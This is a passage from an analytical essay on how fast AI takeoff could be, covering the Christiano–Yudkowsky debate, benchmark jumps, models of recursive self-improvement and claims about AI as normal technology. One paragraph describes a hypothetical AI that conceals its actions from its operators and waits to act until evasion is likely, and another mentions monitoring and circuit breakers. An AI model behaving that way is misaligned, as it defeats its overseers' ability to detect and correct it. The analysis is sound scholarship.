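| 3 | 109 | 8 | 117 | 7% |
| 5 | 116 | 32 | 148 | 15% |
| 7 | 123 | 128 | 251 | 37% |

Total output more than doubles between years 3 and 7, well before any one-year doubling, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. If AI output doubled every month instead, it would overtake human output in about seven months, and total output would more than double within the first year. That takeoff would be fast even though the curves would be just as smooth.

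Christiano therefore has to explain why AI would take about a year, and not a month, to double its impact when it overtakes people. He argues that AI is already improving at a rate we can observe, and he sees no reason for that rate to be wildly different then. However, he thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people could not or would not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to do so.

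### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky accepted that powerful inventions have precursors but denied that the precursors must have much effect. The first nuclear reactor in Chicago was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers built earlier prototypes, but these did not fly at a fifth of the speed. He said that no cryptocurrency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas had carried a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

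Bitcoin and the Wright brothers are weak evidence about AI, because relatively few people were working on either problem and little money was at stake, and Christiano expects surprises under those conditions. He regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. Yudkowsky's best example from AI is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind used to shock the well-established field of protein folding in 2020. Many university groups had competed on the problem for decades, although none had DeepMind's engineers or computers.

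Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the evolution from chimpanzees to humans implies for AI. Christiano argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, such as an ability to do science, and that traits nobody is optimising often change abruptly. Developers will select AI for usefulness at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small genetic change did open up many fields at once, so such designs exist. This makes a jump possible, but it doesn't show that developers will find such a design in one step. Yudkowsky also thought that neural networks might improve more smoothly than evolution did, though he considered the resulting generality shallow.

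He objected to the economic test because output depends on permission as well as ability. If AI designed vaccines in an hour instead of a day, little would change, because approval and manufacturing take most of the time. Laws that restrict house-building would restrict AI builders too. He therefore expected no economic boom before an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules. This is a good objection, because the test cannot distinguish an AI that is unable to do much from one that nobody is allowed to use. World output has not yet passed either of Christiano's thresholds, as both men would have expected at the present level of AI.

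Yudkowsky and Christiano each accused the other of arguing unfairly. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default and asked only whether the arguments for a jump could overturn it. Someone could write the opposite essay, assuming a fast takeoff and criticizing each argument for a slow one. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept describing his opponents as surprised by events without making predictions of his own, and offered to bet on developments by 2025.

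Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about Codex, OpenAI's programming model of 2021. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was an impressive demonstration but still almost useless, and predicted that a series of slightly better coding assistants would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. His prediction has held up well so far. Over many releases from several companies, models have progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours. But Yudkowsky had said that his confident claims were about a later stage, when AI had moved well beyond human thinking, and progress on coding assistants does not test those claims.

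### How a measure can create a jump

Yudkowsky also asked what the vertical axis on a graph of AI progress could possibly be. The choice matters because steady improvement on one scale can look like a leap on another. Suppose that a task has ten steps, that a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is *p* to the power of 10:

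| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

If success at each step rose by 5 percentage points a year from 50 per cent, the model would complete 11 per cent of the tasks after six years and 60 per cent after nine. In the ninth year its score would rise by 25 points, almost six times the average annual gain until then. By AI Impacts' formula, the model would be nearly five years ahead of a straight-line trend, even though its underlying ability had improved steadily.

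The dispute over "emergent abilities" was largely about this effect. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that small language models lacked many abilities that large ones had. On some arithmetic problems, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. This worried people because it suggested that nobody could predict what a larger model would be able to do. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of this sharpness came from how the tests were scored. They found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its scores rose gradually with size.

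Later research showed that scoring is not the whole explanation. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues found the same year that giving weaker models extra training on a task made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they could use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability. Some sharp rises are therefore real but partly predictable, as was the jump when missiles broke the speed record in 1957.

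These studies compared models of different sizes, so they don't directly measure jumps over time. If developers increase the size of their models in small steps, even a steep rise in performance with size is spread over several releases. But a developer that skips several steps might surprise everyone with its next model.

Partial credit can make progress look smooth on a graph even when its practical effects are sudden. A client who needs a bridge has little use for nine tenths of one, and an employer may not let an AI work unsupervised until it completes nearly every task. In the table, raising the success rate of each step from 80 to 99 per cent takes a model from failing at most tasks to completing most of them. The threshold matters less if a person can find and fix the failed steps. At 80 per cent per step, that person would redo only about two steps in ten, so the model would already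 save a lot of work, and its value would grow gradually.

Nobody can help in this way with something the AI is doing against its operators' wishes. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions. If it took ten independent actions and had a 95 per cent chance of concealing each, it would escape notice only 60 per cent of the time. An AI that understood this might do nothing suspicious until its chances improved. Its operators would then see no change until it acted, even though its ability to hide had been growing steadily. This assumes that the AI has such plans and can judge its own chances well, but it shows how smooth improvement could produce a sudden event that isn't just a result of how progress is measured.

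### The capabilities index and ARC-AGI-3

The best score on the ECI, the index that combines many benchmarks, has started rising faster without an obvious jump. Epoch AI found that it rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, but warns that the early data are uncertain. In a later analysis, Epoch AI dates the present trend from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and estimates it at 14 points a year.

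Reasoning models were the most important new method of that period, so they are a good place to look for a jump. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 about three months later. At the earlier rate of 8 points a year, that 6-point gain would have taken about nine months, so o1 was only about half a year ahead of the earlier trend. Even at the extremes of Epoch's margins of error, it would have been about a year ahead. The evidence that reasoning models sped up progress is much clearer than the evidence that they caused a sudden jump.

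A fast trend makes it very hard to meet AI Impacts' definition. At 14 points a year, a model would have to be 140 points above the trend to count as a ten-year discontinuity. The entire rise since GPT-4 is 52 points, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. The sudden advance Greenblatt considers possible, worth two years of progress, would be about 28 points. That would be too small for AI Impacts to record but could still give one company an enormous lead.

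The index stayed close to its trend in 2026. Epoch put the best score at 162 in April and at 167 in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At 15 points a year, a gain of 5 points takes four months, and this one took about 4.4 months. Globaia gives a later figure of 174, but it also lists GPT-4 at 122, and earlier Epoch tables had GPT-4 at nearly 126. The scale has probably changed, so the difference between 167 and 174 may not be a real gain of 7 points.

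Over the same months, scores also rose on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 unfamiliar games. The best score at its launch in March was about 0.5 per cent. In a blog post that spring, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*, ddxgz was surprised that the leading models scored below 1 per cent when the human baseline was 100. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

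Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent, but that score came from a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long sessions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news outlets, including TNW itself, compared the 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still an enormous gain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30 per cent in July, so the rise took several steps and involved more than one company.

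A change to the harness can make a model's score jump even when the model stays the same. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once its harness retained reasoning and condensed long sessions. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but with these settings GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. If a model is stuck on the first level of a game, its score doesn't show how close it is to solving the rest.

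Models probably improved faster at the ARC-AGI-3 games than they did in general, through better training, better use of notes or both. The formula behind the ECI gives each benchmark an S-shaped curve, so even a steady rise in general capability produces a rapid rise in the score as models pass that benchmark's difficulty. But for a gain of only 5 index points to lift the score from GPT-5.5's 0.43 per cent to 62.7 per cent, the curve would have to be steep enough to go from 10 to 90 per cent within about three months at the normal rate of progress. Few benchmarks have risen that fast.

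Errors that compound across steps could explain some of the steepness. If each game were a chain of ten steps, a rise in reliability from 58 to 95 per cent per step would take the overall score from 0.43 to about 62.7 per cent. With a hundred steps, reliability would only have to rise from 94.7 to 99.5 per cent, though errors at each step would then be about eleven times rarer. These figures are only an illustration, because ARC Prize does not score its games by multiplying probabilities in this way.

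The two measures also differ in design. The index draws on more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, so even a huge gain on one of them has little effect on the total. ARC-AGI-3 is a single benchmark built around tasks that people could do and AI could not. Scores on such a test start near zero, so they will almost inevitably rise steeply if models ever master it. AI Impacts similarly found many jumps by looking where jumps seemed likely. The contrast also resembles Grace's finding that particular features jump more often than overall performance. The leap shows that AI can gain an important ability within months, but it is weak evidence that all abilities will leap together.

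The next Astra model launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work. These gains look more like ordinary steps than another leap, though they are the company's own figures and came only two and a half months after the previous model. OpenAI also says the new model cost less than a third as much to run on both tests. A graph of the best scores leaves that out, but at a third of the cost, a developer can run three times as many copies for the same money.

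## Whether AI that improves AI would set off an explosion

When a model becomes cheaper to run, developers can afford to run more copies of it. If those copies do AI research, they help find further savings, and progress could keep getting faster. This feedback could produce a fast takeoff without any single jump, because small steps might come closer and closer together.

### From Good's argument to a rate of growth

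Good thought that a machine better than people at designing machines would design better ones still. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a more careful version of the argument in 2010. With its steps written out, it runs roughly like this:

1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. That AI will design a successor that is better at it again, and so will each successor.
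3. The gains will not shrink from one generation to the next.
4. The generations will follow one another quickly.
5. Nothing will stop the series until AI is far more intelligent than people.

The first two steps are not enough for an explosion. If the first successor were 10 per cent better than its designer, the next 5 per cent better, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent, even if the gains continued forever. Chalmers therefore added a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

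In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2025), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may reach roughly the human level, but he disputes the later steps, which require fast growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chalmers had argued that a small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing invent a computer, while an average person would invent nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing machines, so the example does not connect intelligence with design ability. Fodor made a similar complaint about Bostrom.

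Bostrom modeled improvement as a rate rather than a series of generations. In his rule, intelligence improves at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Once an AI does most of the design work itself, optimization power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, doubling the AI's intelligence doubles its rate of improvement, so growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI gains the same amount each year.

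### When progress speeds up

Researchers now usually put the question in terms of returns to research, written *r*: the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Suppose that the stock of chips is fixed and that AI does all the research. Let *S* be the software level, meaning how much work a given chip can do, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. Then, with suitable units,

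S = E^r

To double *S*, researchers must multiply *E* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. But the software is also twice as efficient by then, so the same chips do research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 | Time for infinitely many |
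|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

When *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the total time never exceeds about 3.4 times the length of the first doubling. When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress keeps slowing. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is an *r* of 1, where growth is exponential. In one of Bostrom's models, according to Thorstad, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and the curve becomes vertical at 18 months. If we treat intelligence like software efficiency, those figures correspond to an *r* of about 4.5.

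The model's prediction of infinity is a sign that it no longer applies. The philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that exponential growth is also a good description of many processes that later level off.

The speed of takeoff depends on how long the first doubling of software efficiency takes, as well as on whether *r* exceeds 1. If the first doubling took a month, software would become a thousand times more efficient in about two years even with an *r* of 0.8, although each doubling would take longer than the last. If the first doubling took three years, the same gain would take nineteen years even with an *r* of 1.2, which would give legislatures plenty of time to respond.

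The derivation assumes that AI can do every research task, that experiments and training take no time or computing power of their own, and that *r* stays the same however far software has already improved. It also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's work. If useful output rose only with the square root of the number of researchers, each doubling at an *r* of 2 would take 0.84 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71. The boundary would stay at 1 as long as *r* was estimated from a period when the research workforce was growing, because the duplication would already have lowered the estimate.

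Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compares his estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Davidson and Houlden's estimate comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a Forethought paper that also models how much automation would speed up research at first and how far software could improve.

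| Estimate | Software | Central *r* | Range | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |

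Most of the central figures are above 1, but four of the five ranges extend below it. The figures may also overstate what extra researchers alone would achieve, because computing power for experiments grew along with research staff and may account for some of the improvement in software.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The semiconductor industry's research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its former level between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only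 because labour and capital increased enormously. Thorstad doubts that AI systems doing research would escape this problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researcher.

Thorstad is right about the trend, but falling productivity does not by itself rule out an explosion. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 41 per cent more effort than the last, but progress still accelerates because research capacity has doubled in the meantime. In semiconductors, annual research effort grew eighteenfold over 43 years, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If cumulative effort grew about as much as annual effort did, *r* for chips was roughly 5, well above the boundary. Thorstad's main example of declining productivity would therefore count as explosive if researchers were all that chip-making needed. His other objections matter more because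 chip-making also needs factories and machinery.

An explosion would require growth to continue for a long time. Chips are approaching physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten atoms across, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Thorstad also recalls a 1960 model that extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect about 11 billion people in 2100. An estimate of *r* from the past decade could mislead in the same way. Ord also concludes from the mathematics that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because slow growth at one stage can offset fast growth at another, and vice versa.

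Thorstad considers the explosion hypothesis so implausible at the outset that its defenders need very strong evidence. That standard fits the claim he disputes, that AI would become as far above people as people are above mice. But a smaller gain could still be a fast takeoff. If software became a thousand times more efficient (about ten doublings) and then stopped improving, a developer could run a thousand times as many AI workers on the same chips.

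Thorstad's last argument is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in ability, for example in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather forecasts. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But as Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithmic. When a rating rises steadily, the odds of beating a given opponent multiply by the same factor each year, so the same progress is linear on one scale and exponential on another. Thorstad's argument works against inferring intelligence directly from transistor counts, but it is less informative about feedback, which depends on how much research the machines can do.

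### Chips, training runs and experiments

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes explosions by how much of the work of improving AI has been automated. In a software explosion, AI finds better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. In the second type, AI also designs better chips. In the third, AI and robots also take over chip production, including the factories. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the same three kinds of feedback and think that coding agents may already be an early stage of the first.

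Thorstad's point that new hardware requires mines, factories and power stations is a strong objection to a sudden explosion of the second or third type, but it doesn't apply to the first. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software improvements could lead to extremely fast progress without additional chips. They identify two other obstacles: training a new system from scratch takes months, and many improvements depend on experiments that use a lot of computing power.

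Training time can severely limit how much AI speeds up progress. Suppose that each new model takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI did the research a hundred times faster, the research would take about a day, but the whole cycle would still take about three months, so progress would only double in speed. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made training and experiments more efficient, so both could become faster too. If each generation halved the training time, the series of three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on would add up to six months. But developers can use a given efficiency gain either to train the next model in half the time or to train a better model in the same time, and until now they have mostly wanted better models.

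The reply works less well for experiments. More efficient software lets researchers run more small experiments on the same chips, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements saved little computing power in small models and a great deal in large ones. A million AI researchers with enough computing power for only a few large experiments would spend much of their time waiting. They might choose those experiments much better than people do, but nobody knows how much that would help. Tadepalli notes that estimates of how well research labour can replace computing power range from not at all to fairly well.

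### Tasks that resist automation

Any research tasks that AI cannot do would also slow the feedback. Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much faster a program will run on better hardware, shows by how much. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose that AI does 90 per cent of research 100 times faster. Of every 100 hours of research, 90 now take 0.9 hours and the other 10 still take 10. The total is 10.9 hours, so research is about 9 times faster overall. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would be only 10 times faster. To make it 50 times faster, AI would have to do 99 per cent of the work 100 times faster.

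A fixed bottleneck would end the explosion. Once research reached the maximum speed the bottleneck allowed, better software could no longer accelerate it, but each doubling would still take more effort than the last. At an *r* of 2, each doubling would take 41 per cent longer than the one before. Even so, a ninefold speed-up would initially fit nine years of research into one. Ord makes the same point with a factor of ten, and warns that AI research could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed.

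The share of tasks that resist automation will probably change. Models do programming better than any other part of AI research, and companies report that AI does a growing share of their research work. But *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes among common errors the assumptions that AI research is just programming and that it is just hill-climbing (making small changes and keeping those that raise a score). Someone also has to choose which problems to work on and recognise when a score no longer measures what matters. Weak spots such as poor long-term memory may therefore slow research too, although good research needs far fewer abilities than running an economy.

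### Two kinds of progress at once

Tadepalli, of the AI policy centre GovAI, built a model in which the automated share of research changes as AI improves. He objects to the usual practice of adding up all research effort into one quantity, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

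Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, while AI can do only some, and both the number of people and the stock of chips are fixed. AI can improve in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do. If an AI writes better code with the same computing power, Tadepalli counts this as efficiency.

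Tadepalli finds that an explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improved, AI would do the tasks it can already do with almost no computing power, but research would have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improved, developers would spread the same amount of computing power over more and more tasks. The slower of the two determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

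The strength of the human bottleneck depends on σ (sigma), which measures how well more work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. It is 0 if it cannot do so at all. If people have to do a share *h* of the tasks, and AI does unlimited work on all the others, research can speed up by at most a factor of

(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

If people still do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is 10 when σ is 0, as under Amdahl's law, and about 370 when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers. A small set of human tasks could therefore be a serious obstacle or a minor one, and the evidence for any particular value of σ is poor.

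Tadepalli estimates returns to efficiency by comparing two growth rates. He estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, based mainly on the decline in the computing power models need to reach a fixed score on a science test, and that the research workforce has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 1.07, just above the boundary. At that value, growth would accelerate very slightly. Once the model settled into its long-run pattern, doubling cumulative research would raise the technology's growth rate by about 5 per cent.

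He measures capability by time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023 on tests by METR, an evaluation organisation. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He calculates from the range of METR's task lengths that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. His central estimate of returns to capability is 3.45, far above the boundary. This estimate relies on a bold extrapolation from tasks of up to about 16 hours to research projects that can take months and may be hard for reasons other than length.

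Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. In 56 per cent of them, returns to efficiency exceeded 1, and in 85 per cent, returns to capability did. Both exceeded 1 together in 49 per cent of the simulations, which therefore produced an explosion. He cautions that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from a period when people did most of the research.

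The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Learning that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. Better measurements of how quickly models become cheaper to run would therefore settle more of the dispute than another test of how well they write code.

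The model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could make an explosion less likely. It also leaves out the possibility that AI will choose research directions much better than any person. In the model, some research tasks always remain for people, but AI might eventually do them all. Either possibility could make an explosion more likely.

### The time each round takes

Most equations for this feedback treat improvement as continuous. Ord thinks this hides the most important quantity, which he calls the generation time. This is how long one improvement takes to help produce the next. In a continuous equation, gains compound at every instant, but in practice someone must usually write an improvement, test it and train a model with it before it can help produce another.

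In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that this can happen only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the gains add up to more than any limit. If the generation times stop shrinking, larger gains can't make up for it.

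However, a fixed generation time does not guarantee slow progress. If each generation adds the square of the current level, a starting level of 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. With a new generation every six months, AI reaches 1,806 after two years and more than 3 million six months later. Such growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time, a limit that would not reassure institutions. Ord regards this kind of growth as the normal result of strong feedback.

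In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he was far from certain. He expects the time each round of improvement takes to reach a minimum. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades, a better training method takes months, and an AI can revise the software around a model in seconds. But the fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes a model good, so they soon run out. He therefore describes an explosion in phases. Progress begins at the speed of human researchers, accelerates as automation shortens each round, continues for a time at a fast but steady percentage rate, and finally levels off. The middle phases could still bring enormous change.

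### Skill at AI research without the rest

A software explosion would not require AI to start with a broad range of superhuman abilities. In Eth and Davidson's argument, AI has to do all of AI research, including choosing questions and designing experiments. In Tadepalli's model, it has to take over a growing share of that work. Neither requires AI to practise law, care for patients, command an army or win an election. The other types of explosion require a wider range of abilities. Designing chips takes a good knowledge of physics and engineering, and producing them takes robots, construction and the management of long supply chains. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years. That would take skill in many sciences, and laboratories or factories for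 testing.

Skill at AI research could therefore come first, and a believer in the package claim can argue that AI systems with that skill would then develop the other abilities within months. This answers the objection that AI still has too many weak spots for a takeoff to begin. But it also weakens the claim that all the abilities would arrive together, since one would have to come first.

The other abilities would not follow automatically. Most of these models describe growth in efficiency, and Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion to distinguish it from growth in intelligence itself. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) similarly distinguishes faster thinking from greater intelligence. If a model cannot judge whether a novel is good, a thousand times as many copies of it would not be able to either. Developers have made much of their recent progress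 by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord suggests that even with unlimited computing power, performance might level off in fields without such checks. The new researchers might discover a way round this, but the equations for *r* don't predict that discovery.

Feedback has a more direct effect on the size of a lead. Suppose *r* is 2, the first doubling takes a year, and a rival starts six months after the leader and learns nothing from it. When the rival starts, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. That ratio grows to about 5 three years after the leader started, and to about 50 four months later, although the rival is still only six months behind. If the rival could copy the leader's methods within a few weeks, the gap would be much smaller. With an *r* of 1, the ratio would stay at about 1.4.

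## Whether greater capability brings greater power

Software fifty times as efficient as a rival's would not necessarily make its owner fifty times as powerful. The distinction between capability and power is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them. They expect even very capable systems to change the economy over decades.

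### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", partly because they think intelligence has no single scale. They mainly object that the term conflates capability, or what a system can do, with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. For example, a brilliant engineer in a prison cell is highly capable but has very little power.

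Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence from human history. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their ancestors before technology, but they can change the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. In a sense, this already makes them "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another such tool and see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people using it.

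That comparison works only while the people contribute something. In chess, as the essay concedes, a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. If the same became true in other fields, people with AI would be no more capable than AI alone. They would still own the computers and have the right to switch them off, but that power depends on law and security rather than skill.

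Grace also doubts that intelligence brings as much advantage as people assume. In *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022), she compares a Stone Age genius with an average person in present-day America. The American has far more power because other people made and shared discoveries over thousands of years. So a machine cleverer than any individual would not necessarily be more powerful than humanity. But AI systems start with much of that shared knowledge and might pool their own discoveries, so her argument is stronger against a single clever machine than against a large population of such machines.

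Narayanan and Kapoor think the distinction also suggests a way to keep control. They describe a chain in which greater capability leads to greater power, which leads to loss of control, and they would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. Operators can give a system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a set limit. People who worry about superintelligence mostly expect AI to become powerful and try to give it the right aims.

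### From a new method to a changed economy

In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They describe four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the first three with language models, an AI code editor, and individuals using AI to create simple apps.

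Each stage has its own delays. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies couldn't safely let unproven cars practise everywhere at once. Users also take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

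Adaptation can take longest. Electric motors brought little gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they trained and organised workers. Caution adds to the delay in hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

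Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new method takes two years to invent, products take another three, users need five to learn them, and organisations and laws need fifteen to adapt. The whole process takes 25 years. If AI made the first stage a hundred times faster, the process would still take about 23 years, provided the later stages didn't speed up. But a very capable AI might also build the products, teach the users and draft the new procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits, such as regulation and the need to test things on real people, lie outside the AI, so better AI design can't remove them.

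Two findings from 2026 fit their account. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Either something other than writing code was holding programmers back, or much of the extra code was worth little. The consulting firm McKinsey reported the same year that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on their earnings had stayed at 37 per cent.

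The McKinsey figure is the weaker evidence. It counts companies that report an effect, so it wouldn't change if the effect doubled at every one of them. Competition can also pass the gains to customers as lower prices, which leaves earnings unchanged. In law, according to the guide, better tools can escalate the contest between the two sides. Both findings mainly concern ordinary business use, and they don't show how quickly an AI company can start using its own models.

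### What Narayanan and Kapoor predicted

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world intellectual tasks. They argue that chance limits performance at many others, and that people are already close to that limit.

They name forecasting and persuasion as examples. They predict that AI will never "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, least of all when the people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that the predictions need to be more precise, since it isn't clear how much to allow for small human failings such as impatience.

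### Persuasion in text conversations

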